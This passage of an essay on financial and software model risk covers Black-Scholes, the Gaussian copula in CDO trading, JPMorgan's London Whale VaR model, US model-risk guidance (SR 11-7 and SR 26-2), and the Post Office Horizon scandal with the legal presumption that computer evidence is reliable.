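C = S · Φ(d₁) − K · e^(−rT) · Φ(d₂)

d₁ = ( ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) · T ) / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the price of the option, S the price of the share, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on a riskless loan. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share price moves in a year, and it is the only input a trader has to estimate. For a $100 share, a $100 strike price, six months left and an interest rate of 4 percent, the formula gives $6.63 if volatility is 20 percent and $9.39 if it is 30 percent.

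The formula comes from an argument about hedging. In the example with 20 percent volatility, Φ(d₁) is 0.58, so a trader who has sold one option can offset its risk by buying 0.58 of a share, partly with borrowed money, and adjusting the holding as the share price moves. Under the formula's assumptions, this portfolio ends up worth exactly what the trader owes on the option, whatever the share does. The option must therefore cost the same as the portfolio, regardless of whether anyone expects the share to rise. If it cost more, traders could sell options, run the hedge and keep the difference without risk, and they would do so until the gap closed.

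The assumptions behind the Black-Scholes formula were far from true in 1973, as MacKenzie pointed out in *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003). Its derivation assumes trading without commissions, unlimited borrowing at the riskless rate and short selling (selling borrowed shares) without penalty. But commissions were high, American rules prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and short sellers lost most of the interest on their proceeds. The formula also assumes that changes in the logarithm of the share price follow a bell curve, which makes very large moves almost impossible. Black knew this, and in 1988 published "The Holes in Black-Scholes".

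### How Chicago prices came to fit

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the year the formula appeared. At first the formula fitted prices there poorly, even worse than in the small New York market where Black and Scholes first tested it. Black then started a service selling sheets of theoretical prices to traders. Traders used the sheets to compare options on the same share, then sold the relatively expensive ones and bought the relatively cheap ones. This trading pushed prices towards the formula's values.

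A standard way to test the formula's fit is to enter an option's market price and solve for the volatility that would produce it, called implied volatility. In the model a share has only one volatility, so all options on it with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility. By the second half of the 1970s, the remaining differences were too small to matter economically.

The formula also helped change the market's rules. Options had long been seen as gambling, but the exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that people stopped using the word once they could talk about efficient pricing. Regulators let the exchange's market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, hedge entirely with borrowed money if their shareholdings stayed close to the formula's hedge ratio. The model had unrealistically assumed that traders could borrow without limit, and this rule made the assumption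 realistic for market makers who hedged as the formula prescribed.

MacKenzie calls this effect performativity, meaning that using a theory makes the world more like the theory. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, he concedes that the formula had to be roughly defensible before its use could improve the fit (MacKenzie, 2006). If an algebra mistake had doubled every price, using the formula would not have made it accurate, because anyone who bought at those prices would have lost money steadily. Another explanation for the improved fit is that the formula was right all along and traders took a few years to learn it, but then the fit should have lasted, and it did not.

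### Why the formula survived the crash

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 index of American shares fell about 20 percent, and futures on the index fell 29 percent. Under the formula's assumptions, the probability of the fall in the futures was about 1 in 10^160. The clearing system that settles trades in Chicago came close to failing overnight.

Since the 1987 crash, options on the same share or index with the same expiry date have had different implied volatilities depending on their strike prices, a pattern traders call the volatility skew. Traders had learned that crashes happen and may have begun charging more for options that pay out in one, but MacKenzie cites research finding that the skew is too large for realistic crash risk to explain fully. He suggests that it partly reflects market participants' efforts to protect the market against another near-collapse. Portfolio insurance, a hedging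 technique based on option theory, may have made the crash worse, but nobody has been able to establish by how much.

Traders kept the formula anyway, mostly for quoting option prices to one another. An option to buy IBM at $240 within three months and an option to sell it at $200 within six are hard to compare in dollars but easy to compare by implied volatility. One trader might offer to buy an option at 20 percent and another to sell it at 24, and they could settle on 22 and use the formula to convert that into a dollar price. Neither has to believe that the share has a single volatility, because they only need to agree on the conversion.

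Millo and MacKenzie (2009), in *The usefulness of inaccurate models*, argue that financial risk management methods succeeded mainly because they helped with communication and organisation, and less because they were accurate. Trading firms, the options clearinghouse and the securities regulator all adopted methods based on Black-Scholes. The model was inaccurate in October 1987, when the market needed it most, but it remained useful afterwards.

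This defence works better for quoting a price than for controlling risk. The error largely cancels out when two traders convert with the same wrong formula, but it costs money when a trader hedges with it. Wilmott, a former critic of Black-Scholes, recalls in *Science in Finance IX* that he joined a hedge fund that had to price hundreds of series of options in real time, and found the better models too slow. The fund went back to a slightly modified Black-Scholes for pricing, but used worst-case scenarios to manage the risk of extreme events. Derman, in *sophisticated vulgarity*, similarly says that the most usable financial models rely on "variables the crowd uses", and warns against treating such a model as a law of nature rather than a limited starting point.

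### What quants disliked about the Gaussian copula

Bankers hoped to repeat this success with the Gaussian copula, the model of joint default that the rating agencies also used for CDOs. MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, a colleague at Edinburgh, studied its use in two papers drawing on 114 interviews with people in the market. Twenty-nine of the interviews were with quants, eight of them before the crisis began in summer 2007.

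MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, introduced the idea of an evaluation culture to explain the quants' standards. An evaluation culture is a set of practices, beliefs and preferences about how to value financial products, which people in many firms share and teach to newcomers. A quant on one bank's derivatives desk may have more in common with quants at rival banks than with mortgage specialists at their own. Quants also build reputations with their counterparts elsewhere, which helps them change jobs.

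The culture of derivatives desks grew out of Black-Scholes. The desks expect a proper model to find a hedge and derive the price from the hedge's cost. A textbook by two quants explains the idea with a bookmaker who knows that one horse has a 25 percent chance of winning and its only rival has 75 percent. Customers have bet $5,000 on the first horse and $10,000 on the second. If the bookmaker sets odds from the true chances, he loses $5,000 when the first horse wins. If he sets them from the amounts bet, as though the chances were one-third and two-thirds, he breaks even whichever horse wins. Derivatives quants likewise use probabilities extracted from market prices, which needn't match the real chances.

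By this standard the Gaussian copula was a poor model. Of the eight quants interviewed before the crisis, five gave an opinion of it. Four were negative, including three who had helped develop it. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, came closest to defending it but admitted that it underestimates extreme events.

Quants complained that the model never fitted market prices without an ad hoc adjustment. In the model, correlation is a property of the whole pool of debts, so one figure should reproduce the prices of every tranche, but quants always needed a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones. They also objected that the model's prices weren't based on the cost of hedging. One interviewee agreed with colleagues who called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation", meaning that it drew a smooth line through known prices without explaining them.

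Until about 2005, quants could say they had nothing better. Alternatives that fit their standards better then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched to one, and it was a fairly small participant in the market.

### Communication, hedging and bonuses

MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, attribute the copula's survival to its uses within and between banks. Traders used it, as they used Black-Scholes, to communicate with each other. They worked backwards from a price to the correlation it implied, and could agree a complicated deal in the evening by fixing the correlation at, say, 12 percent, so that the price would adjust fairly if the market moved overnight.

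The Gaussian copula worked less well than Black-Scholes as a shared way to quote prices, because it had no simple formula and each bank's program solved it a little differently. Given identical inputs, one program might put a tranche's spread at 0.99 percent and another at 1.01 percent, which was enough to hold up a deal. In 2004 J.P. Morgan tried to persuade everyone to quote prices with a simplified version that fitted in a spreadsheet. It offered this version only as a quoting convention, but rivals told clients that J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model, and the effort failed in the United States.

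The copula's more important use was to let banks record profits early. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for 100 and the bank's model values it at 95. The bank can record the profit of 5 at once or spread it over ten years. Traders badly wanted it recorded at once, because their bonuses depended on the year's profit and almost all of them would have left the bank within ten years. Bankers called profit recorded this way "Day 1 P&L", for profit and loss.

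After the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, regulators and auditors became suspicious of profits booked this way. A bank had to show them that it had observed the inputs to its valuation and had hedged the contract well enough to make the profit reasonably secure. Auditors accepted a correlation as observed if a bank had extracted it from market prices using the standard model, the Gaussian copula. Risk controllers used the same model to decide whether a trader's hedges were adequate. The evidence was partly circular, because the correlation could be observed only by using the copula.

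Banks also checked themselves against one another through a service called Totem. Each month it sent trading desks a set of imaginary CDOs to price, and returned the other desks' answers anonymously. A desk whose prices were too far from the average got nothing back. A bank's accountants were happy if its desk's prices were close to everyone else's, and the easiest way to get close was to use the same model with similar inputs. The version of the copula that became the market standard came from J.P. Morgan, which didn't use it for its own valuations until a year later, when everyone else had adopted it.

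If a quant had invented a better model while other banks still set prices with the copula, its hedges would have looked wrong and might have lost money for years. A quant who described this problem to MacKenzie and Spears in 2007 thought the inventor would be proved right only after leaving the bank. The same quant said that without a standard model, the bank couldn't have booked profits and its traders would have left for competitors.

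It was reasonable for a bank to copy its peers and use the copula to predict tomorrow's price, because that price depended on what other banks would pay. But their use of it was a weak reason to book ten years' profit in advance, since agreement among banks is much better evidence of what a contract would sell for today than of what it will eventually pay. Traders kept their bonuses even if the consensus was wrong and the bank lost money.

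### Were the insiders fooled?

In May 2005 S&P cut the debt of General Motors and Ford to junk. Hedge funds had sold insurance on the riskiest tranches of corporate debt and bought it on the middle ones, in proportions that were balanced according to the standard copula model. The downgrades raised fears of defaults by individual companies, which mainly threaten the riskiest tranches. One large fund apparently began to unwind its position, others followed, and prices moved against all of them. On some days the model could not reproduce market prices at any correlation.

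At the time, a banker told the journalist Gillian Tett that people had thought the models "almost infallible". One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees rejected this, saying every trader knew such a position was balanced only "if nothing else changes".

MacKenzie and Spears side with the interviewee, arguing that the people they met were not "model dopes", their term for users who accept a model's output without thinking. The interviews from before the crisis support this, but only five quants gave an opinion then, and all of them may have had the events of 2005 in mind. They also built models, and according to the certainty trough, people who build models tend to doubt them. The interviews reveal less about the accountants and risk controllers who treated the copula as the standard. Some people in the wider market had no view of the model at all. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at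 a firm managing mortgage CDOs which correlation model it used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had relied on the agencies' software.

The derivatives desks came through 2007–2008 better than the CDO business. Their models again failed to match prices, and some desks lost around a billion dollars, but the losses big enough to bring down a global bank, which MacKenzie and Spears put at $20–50 billion, came from mortgage CDOs. Daily repricing and the insistence on hedging probably limited the desks' losses. Afterwards, quants patched the copula by assuming that creditors recover less of their money in bad times, and kept using it.

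For *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (Anthony, 2018), the organisational researcher Callen Anthony spent two years observing an investment bank and compared how different groups checked the output of their software. The software had built-in assumptions that bankers would once have made themselves. The bankers could not test its output against a physical result, as an engineer can, and they had no settled theory to check it against. Anthony found that people in one group changed how they used their tools when colleagues left. A theoretical essay in the same work proposes that status affects whether professionals try to find out what assumptions are built into their software. If so, a bank could employ people able to question a model and still have a model that nobody there understands, because questioning it was somebody else's job or would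 have looked bad.

### The London Whale

Value at risk, or VaR, is a bank's estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan Chase defined it as the loss it expected to exceed on about one trading day in twenty. In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a position in credit derivatives so large that other traders nicknamed the trader behind it the London Whale.

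In January the position pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. Managers raised the limit temporarily and pressed for approval of a new VaR model, already in development, that would produce a lower figure. The bank's model reviewers approved it at the end of the month, and the office's VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million.

JPMorgan's task force reported in January 2013 that the new model's developer had never built a VaR model before. Staff ran the model through a chain of spreadsheets, copying and pasting the data by hand. One spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would have recorded a change of 4.8 percent instead of 9.5 percent. The task force thought this error probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered the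 VaR.

The reviewers had noticed the copying and pasting and considered it prone to error. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the business had rushed the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook such flaws.

The position lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The spreadsheet removed one reason to reduce the position while that was still possible, though it did not cause the loss. There were other warnings, including more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, according to a US Senate subcommittee. Quants tolerated the copula's known faults because it was useful, but here the managers wanted a particular answer, and the model's reviewers didn't have the standing to make them wait.

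### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

American regulators had already addressed this kind of failure in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, it warned that a model can do harm because it contains errors or because people use it for the wrong purpose, even if it is sound. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017.

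SR 11-7 called for banks to keep an inventory of their models, recording each model's purpose and whether it had passed review. It also called for validation by people who had not built the model and did not stand to gain from its approval. Validators were to examine the theory and data behind the model, monitor whether it still worked as conditions changed, and compare its output with actual outcomes. Banks were expected to review each model at least once a year.

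The principle behind all this was effective challenge, which is criticism by people who understand the model, are independent of its makers and have enough influence to get it changed. JPMorgan's reviewers had spotted a serious weakness, so they evidently had some of the necessary competence, but they lacked influence. Effective challenge would have had less effect on the Gaussian copula, because many competent people already criticised it and the whole market gave banks reasons to keep it.

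### The 2026 replacement

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge, validation and inventories, but describes them as good or common practice and leaves much more for each bank to decide. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no annual timetable, and a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it applies extra controls. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

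When validators can't check a model's theory, the guidance also lets them instead use interpretability measures, which estimate how inputs affect the output, or benchmarking, which compares the model with others. That makes it easier to approve machine-learning systems that work well for reasons nobody can state. But the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving".

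The agencies justify the change by citing fifteen years of supervisory experience and feedback from banks, and argue that practices suited to one bank may be wrong for another. Applying the same scrutiny to every model also takes up reviewers' time on models that hardly matter. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the OCC had to tell community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The older guidance, SR 11-7, did not prevent the London Whale losses. Less has also changed in law than the wording suggests, because SR 11-7 was guidance too, and a 2021 rule had already stopped examiners from penalising banks simply for not following guidance.

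The main argument against it is that internal reviewers get much of their influence from the regulator. A reviewer who can say that examiners will object is harder to overrule than one who can only appeal to good practice. The exception for urgent business needs is also a worry, because JPMorgan's managers would certainly have called their need urgent. Totem had already exposed a weakness in benchmarking. If every bank uses a similar model, their results will agree whether or not they are right. The guidance also recommends comparing output with real outcomes, which is the better safeguard, but for rare events such as corporate defaults the evidence can take years to arrive.

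The guidance's exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to judge. Rules written for statistical models may fit such systems badly, since a chatbot that drafts a credit memo produces no single number to compare with an outcome. Under the guidance, banks must choose suitable controls for these systems through their ordinary risk management. For now, they have less specific advice about these systems than about the models they understand better. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

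## The Post Office's Horizon accounting system

The quants who doubted the Gaussian copula worked alongside the traders who used it, and both could see when it failed to match market prices. With Horizon, the people who knew about the faults were engineers at a supplier, while those who paid for them mostly ran small shops and could not look inside the system.

Post Office Ltd, which the British government owns, runs most of its branches through self-employed contractors called sub-postmasters. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, a computer system built by a company that is now part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each counter transaction and kept each branch's accounts. For more than a decade the Post Office used those accounts as proof that sub-postmasters had stolen from it.

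### How a software fault became a debt

Horizon worked out how much cash a branch should be holding:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

The sub-postmaster then counted the notes and coins. If the count was less than the expected figure, the difference was a shortfall. A shortfall could mean that somebody had stolen money or handed out too much change. It could also mean that the software had recorded too much cash coming in or too little going out, in which case no money was missing.

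Every cash count tested Horizon's results as well as the branch, and the Post Office had thousands of these tests to learn from each month. But when a count didn't match Horizon's figures, the Post Office treated the mismatch as evidence only about the branch.

The standard contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their "own negligence, carelessness or error", and for all losses caused by their assistants. In practice the Post Office demanded payment for any shortfall a sub-postmaster couldn't explain. From 2005 sub-postmasters had to close their accounts each month before they could trade in the next. Horizon let them cover a shortfall with their own money or accept it as a debt, but gave them no option to dispute it. Some who couldn't pay entered a cash figure that matched Horizon's and hoped the error would correct itself. This was false accounting, which was a criminal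 offence even if the original shortfall wasn't real.

A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland shows how a false shortfall could arise. In October 2015 a clerk was booking in a pouch containing £8,000 for an outreach service, a part-time counter run from a larger branch. The clerk scanned the pouch's barcode and pressed Enter. The screen didn't move on as it should have, so the clerk pressed Enter three more times. Each of the four presses recorded a delivery of £8,000. Horizon therefore showed £32,000 received, and the outreach service appeared to be £24,000 short.

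Each pouch had its own barcode and could arrive only once, so a simple check would have blocked the second entry. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 such duplicates over the previous five years. Staff had already corrected 108 of them, but one at a time, without anyone identifying the fault that caused them.

### The prosecution of Seema Misra

In England and Wales an organisation that believes it is the victim of a crime can bring its own prosecution, and the Post Office did this routinely. Its investigators and lawyers decided whether to charge people who owed it money.

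Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005, and shortfalls appeared almost at once. She put in her own money and at first suspected her staff, some of whom she had caught stealing. In January 2008 Post Office auditors found the branch about £74,000 short. The Post Office charged her with theft and false accounting. She admitted the false accounting but denied the theft.

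Her trial was due in 2009, just after the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon for their losses. The judge postponed it so that the defence could look into the system. The defence expert, Charles McLachlan, could not examine Horizon itself and received transaction records for only part of the period. He could suggest ways Horizon might have failed, but could not show that any of them had happened. Judges refused several applications to stop the case over missing disclosure.

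Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, was the main witness for Horizon at the trial in October 2010. The defence had learned of one fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, in which one counter failed to show a cash transfer made at another. Staff could then enter the transfer twice. Jenkins agreed that the fault had existed but said Fujitsu had fixed it in 2006. He also said it would have left traces, which he had not found at West Byfleet.

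The judge told the jury there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money. He also reminded them of the prosecution's argument that Horizon was a "tried and tested system" in use at thousands of branches. The jury convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

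Days before the trial, Jenkins had written a note about a different fault. In the version of Horizon introduced that year, some shortfalls and surpluses disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the central accounts. This fault could not have caused Misra's losses, which were older, but the defence would have wanted to know about it because the prosecution was telling the jury that Horizon was reliable. Documents disclosed to the public inquiry show that the note reached the lawyer three days before the trial opened. He told the inquiry that he had not known about the fault at the time. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021.

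### Who knew

Fujitsu's support engineers knew the most about Horizon's faults. They kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to handle them, and a database of individual incidents called PEAKs. One engineer wrote that the Callendar Square fault had "been around for years" and affected several branches in most weeks. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had known before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses and gains.

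Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline usually reached staff who worked from scripts and lacked the engineers' knowledge. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang 91 times about shortfalls. Jo Hamilton, in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions and watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double on the screen. Many callers remember staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble.

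Some Post Office managers knew about particular faults. In autumn 2010 they met Fujitsu staff to discuss the fault in Jenkins's note. The minutes recorded a risk that news of the fault could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases where Horizon's accuracy was disputed. One proposed remedy was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into an affected branch's accounts. The minutes recorded a risk of questions about "tampering", and a moral objection to changing a branch's data without telling the branch.

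So people at that meeting knew that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts from outside. In the original version of Horizon, its engineers could insert transactions through a branch's own counter, which made them look like the sub-postmaster's work. A prosecution that relied on Horizon's records had to assume that only people in the branch could have made the entries. The accountancy firm Deloitte warned the Post Office in 2014 that the controls did not rule out remote alteration, but the Post Office still publicly denied in 2015 that it was possible.

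This resembles the certainty trough, in that the engineers had doubts while the managers who depended on their work were confident. But the engineers' doubts did not reach the courts, partly because their employer had a contract to protect.

### Why the complaints did not add up

Sub-postmasters began to complain about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. Anyone with all the complaints and Fujitsu's error log could have matched the two, but the Post Office handled each complaint as a dispute with one branch about one sum of money, and the sub-postmaster had to find the cause. Confidential settlements kept some of the disputes private.

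The prosecutions then produced evidence in Horizon's favour. A defendant charged with theft could often avoid trial, and perhaps prison, by admitting false accounting and repaying the money. Hamilton accepted such a deal, which also required her not to blame Horizon. No court examined Horizon in these cases, but the Post Office could count each guilty plea as another case in which it had been right.

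Castleton refused to pay and the Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial. In 2007 the High Court decided that Horizon had been working properly and that his shortfall of about £23,000 was real. Legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him. The Post Office could now cite the judgment when other people complained.

The complaints began to accumulate once sub-postmasters found one another. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales after refusing to accept its shortfalls, helped found the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009. Members of Parliament who had received similar letters from constituents pressed the Post Office to bring in outside investigators, and it hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. By 2016 Bates and his colleagues had enough claimants, about 555, for a group action in the High Court.

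### The 2019 judgments

Mr Justice Fraser gave two main judgments in that case. In March 2019 he ruled on the contracts, holding among other things that the Post Office had to show that a shortfall was a genuine loss for which the sub-postmaster was liable. In December he ruled on Horizon itself.

Fraser found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The two sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 distinct faults had left lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser also found that Fujitsu could change branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He called the original Horizon, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". He considered its replacement somewhat better, though not good enough to justify the Post Office's confidence, and the version introduced in 2017 far more robust. He compared the Post Office's denials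 to insisting that the earth is flat, and later referred his concerns about evidence from Fujitsu employees to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

The claimants almost didn't get the records that proved their case. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) traces the Post Office's changing answers about the Known Error Log. Its solicitors first questioned whether the log existed. Its barrister then called the log "a complete red herring". After the court decided that the log existed and was relevant, the Post Office argued that it had no power to hand it over because Fujitsu held it. The Post Office disclosed the log in 2018, about 18 years after the first prosecutions. It also released 218,000 PEAK records two weeks before the experts were due to exchange reports.

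Fujitsu also held an audit record of every keystroke in a branch, the best available evidence of what had happened there. Marshall and colleagues point out that Fujitsu was obliged by contract to supply this record, but that the Post Office often didn't obtain it, perhaps because Fujitsu charged for access.

The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, had argued that faults were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, because they were rare compared with the huge number of accounts Horizon had processed and checks caught most of them. Fraser rejected his statistics. A more general problem with this kind of argument is that theft may also be rare. Suppose that 12,000 branches each close their accounts twelve times a year, for a total of 144,000 accounts. If a software fault creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000, and theft creates a large real one in one in 5,000, there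 will be about 14 false shortfalls and 29 real ones a year. If the company prosecutes everybody with a large shortfall, about a third of the defendants will be innocent, even though software faults affect only 0.01 percent of the accounts.

### Section 69 and the presumption of reliability

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 restricted the use of computer records in court. A party relying on such a record had to show that improper use of the computer had not made the record inaccurate, and that the computer had either been working properly or had malfunctioned only in ways that did not affect the record.

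The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. It argued that proving a computer's condition was becoming harder as systems grew more complicated. It also argued that the section did not address the main source of error, because most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from people entering the wrong data. Courts had also made the test easy to pass. In *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working.

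After the repeal, courts applied to computers an older rule about mechanical devices such as clocks and speedometers. Under this presumption of reliability, a court presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If there is, the party relying on the computer must prove that it was reliable, and in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

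In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020), the software engineers Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas argued against the presumption. They developed the argument with lawyers in the 2021 paper by Marshall and colleagues. They object first to the idea that a computer is either working or not working. Any large program contains many faults, each of which causes a wrong result only with a particular combination of inputs, so the program can be right millions of times and wrong in the case before the court, without any outward sign of trouble.

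Marshall and colleagues write that ten errors per thousand lines of code is considered good, and that programmers rarely if ever get down to one. They describe Horizon as having tens of millions of lines. Even at one error per thousand, ten million lines would contain 10,000 errors. Most would probably never matter, but nobody could say in advance which ones would. Marshall and colleagues also cite a study of the software in a military transport aircraft, which had been written to a civilian aviation safety standard. It had about 23 faults per thousand lines, of which 1.4 could have endangered people or the environment.

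Their other objection is that defendants can't easily find the evidence they need to displace the presumption, even though in theory they need very little. To get the other side's error records, a defendant usually has to say which fault the records might reveal, and courts tend to reject a more general request as a "fishing expedition". Misra's defence had heard of one fault by chance, but couldn't identify the others in order to request their records.

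Marshall and colleagues propose disclosure in two stages. The party relying on a computer would first hand over records that any well-run system has, such as its error log, audit reports and history of changes. If these were missing or showed serious problems, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable enough for the evidence in question. This is better than going back to section 69, because an error log is much harder to produce without thought than a certificate. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu's witnesses still used the language of section 69 in their statements for the Post Office, assuring courts that the system had been operating properly "at all material times", which did nothing to protect the defendants.

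The history of Capture also suggests that section 69 offered little protection. Capture was an accounting program that some branches ran on ordinary PCs in the 1990s, before Horizon. The Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls in Capture accounts while section 69 was still in force. In 2024 the consultancy Kroll, which reviewed the program for the government, found a reasonable likelihood that Capture had created shortfalls. The courts have not yet settled how many of these convictions were wrong. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026), a group of advisers told the Post Office in June 2026 that there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. By November the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice had sent a third Capture conviction to the Court of Appeal, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon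 Scandal News*.

### The inquiry's first volume

The government set up a public inquiry in 2020. It has held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses. Williams published Volume 1 of his report in July 2025, ahead of the rest, because he wanted to address the harm to people first and speed up compensation.

Williams found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and he expected the number to rise by at least hundreds. The harm ranged from repaying tens of pounds to imprisonment, bankruptcy or serious illness. Roughly 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. The BBC reported that at least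 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and that ten of them had attempted it. City AM also reports 13 suicides, but Williams writes more cautiously in his introduction that some of those who died "are said to have been driven to despair and suicide".

Williams concluded that a number of Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He found that a number of employees at both the Post Office and Fujitsu did know that the version that followed in 2010 could make them. He also warned, based on evidence from Fujitsu and current postmasters, that the version still in use may be less reliable than Fraser had thought. Williams has left the detailed evidence about who knew what for a later volume, and an inquiry of this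 kind has no power to decide whether anyone broke the law.

### Misplaced trust or concealment?

The phrase "knew or should have known" covers two quite different failures, because a person who had a duty to question a system may have honestly trusted it, whereas one who knew and kept quiet was deceiving others.

Many of those involved probably trusted Horizon. An investigator sent to a branch saw a precise figure for missing money, a sub-postmaster who could not explain it, and often a false cash declaration. Colleagues said the system was sound, and most defendants pleaded guilty. This was weak evidence, since it all depended on Horizon or on pressure to plead guilty, but it could easily convince someone who saw only that part of the process. Jenkins told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained to him the duties of an expert witness.

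Senior managers' behaviour is much harder to describe as trust. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He advised against an independent review, partly because "any investigation would need to be disclosed in court" and any sign that the Post Office doubted its own system could halt prosecutions. If the Post Office had simply been confident in Horizon, it would have expected a review to help its prosecutions.

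In July 2013 Second Sight reported on Horizon faults that the Post Office had admitted to it. Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, then warned that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of, and that the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. The Post Office soon stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence, but people already convicted did not see Clarke's advice until 2020. In the meantime the Post Office fought the group action and told the court that Horizon was robust. From 2013 at the latest, concealment describes the Post Office's conduct better than lack of understanding does, at least for the lawyers and managers who had the advice. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it held that the failures of investigation and disclosure were bad enough to make the prosecutions an affront to the court's conscience.

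In a January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the UK Ministry of Justice also attributes the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It adds that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is true, and the Misra trial supports it. The prosecution called a witness to defend Horizon, and the jury believed him.

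But the presumption made concealment easier. As a prosecutor, the Post Office had a legal duty to disclose material that might undermine its case or help the defence, whether or not the defendant had found a fault, and it failed to do so. But because of the presumption, it did not have to prove that Horizon worked until a defendant produced evidence that it didn't, so a court could convict without ever hearing that the error log existed. The presumption also let people who trusted Horizon keep trusting it, since a prosecutor who never had to prove that the system worked had little reason to ask Fujitsu how often it failed. The press release concedes part of this, saying that a change could leave defendants better equipped and put more responsibility on whoever supplies the evidence.

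### Reform through court rules

The press release announced a consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The UK government wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. It proposed to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, including text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Excluding breathalyser readings is more debatable because a breathalyser also calculates its result, and the decision seems to have more to do with the number of drink-driving cases than with how the device works.

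PROBabLE Futures, an academic research project on the use of algorithms in criminal justice, replied to the consultation. Its *Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025) argues for moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and its expert witnesses. It notes that even a software expert may struggle to explain many algorithmic systems, so a defendant has little chance of showing what went wrong. The consultation closed in April 2025. The government promised a summary of the responses but had not added one to the consultation's web page by September 2026.

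Some members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, would have abolished the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Courts would have had to be satisfied that such evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. In the debate on 10 March 2026, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, said he had met the minister and thought she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. He said this might be the right approach, but noted that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions for digital evidence and that their courts still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment,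 saying she trusted the minister to keep going. The bill became law on 29 April without it.

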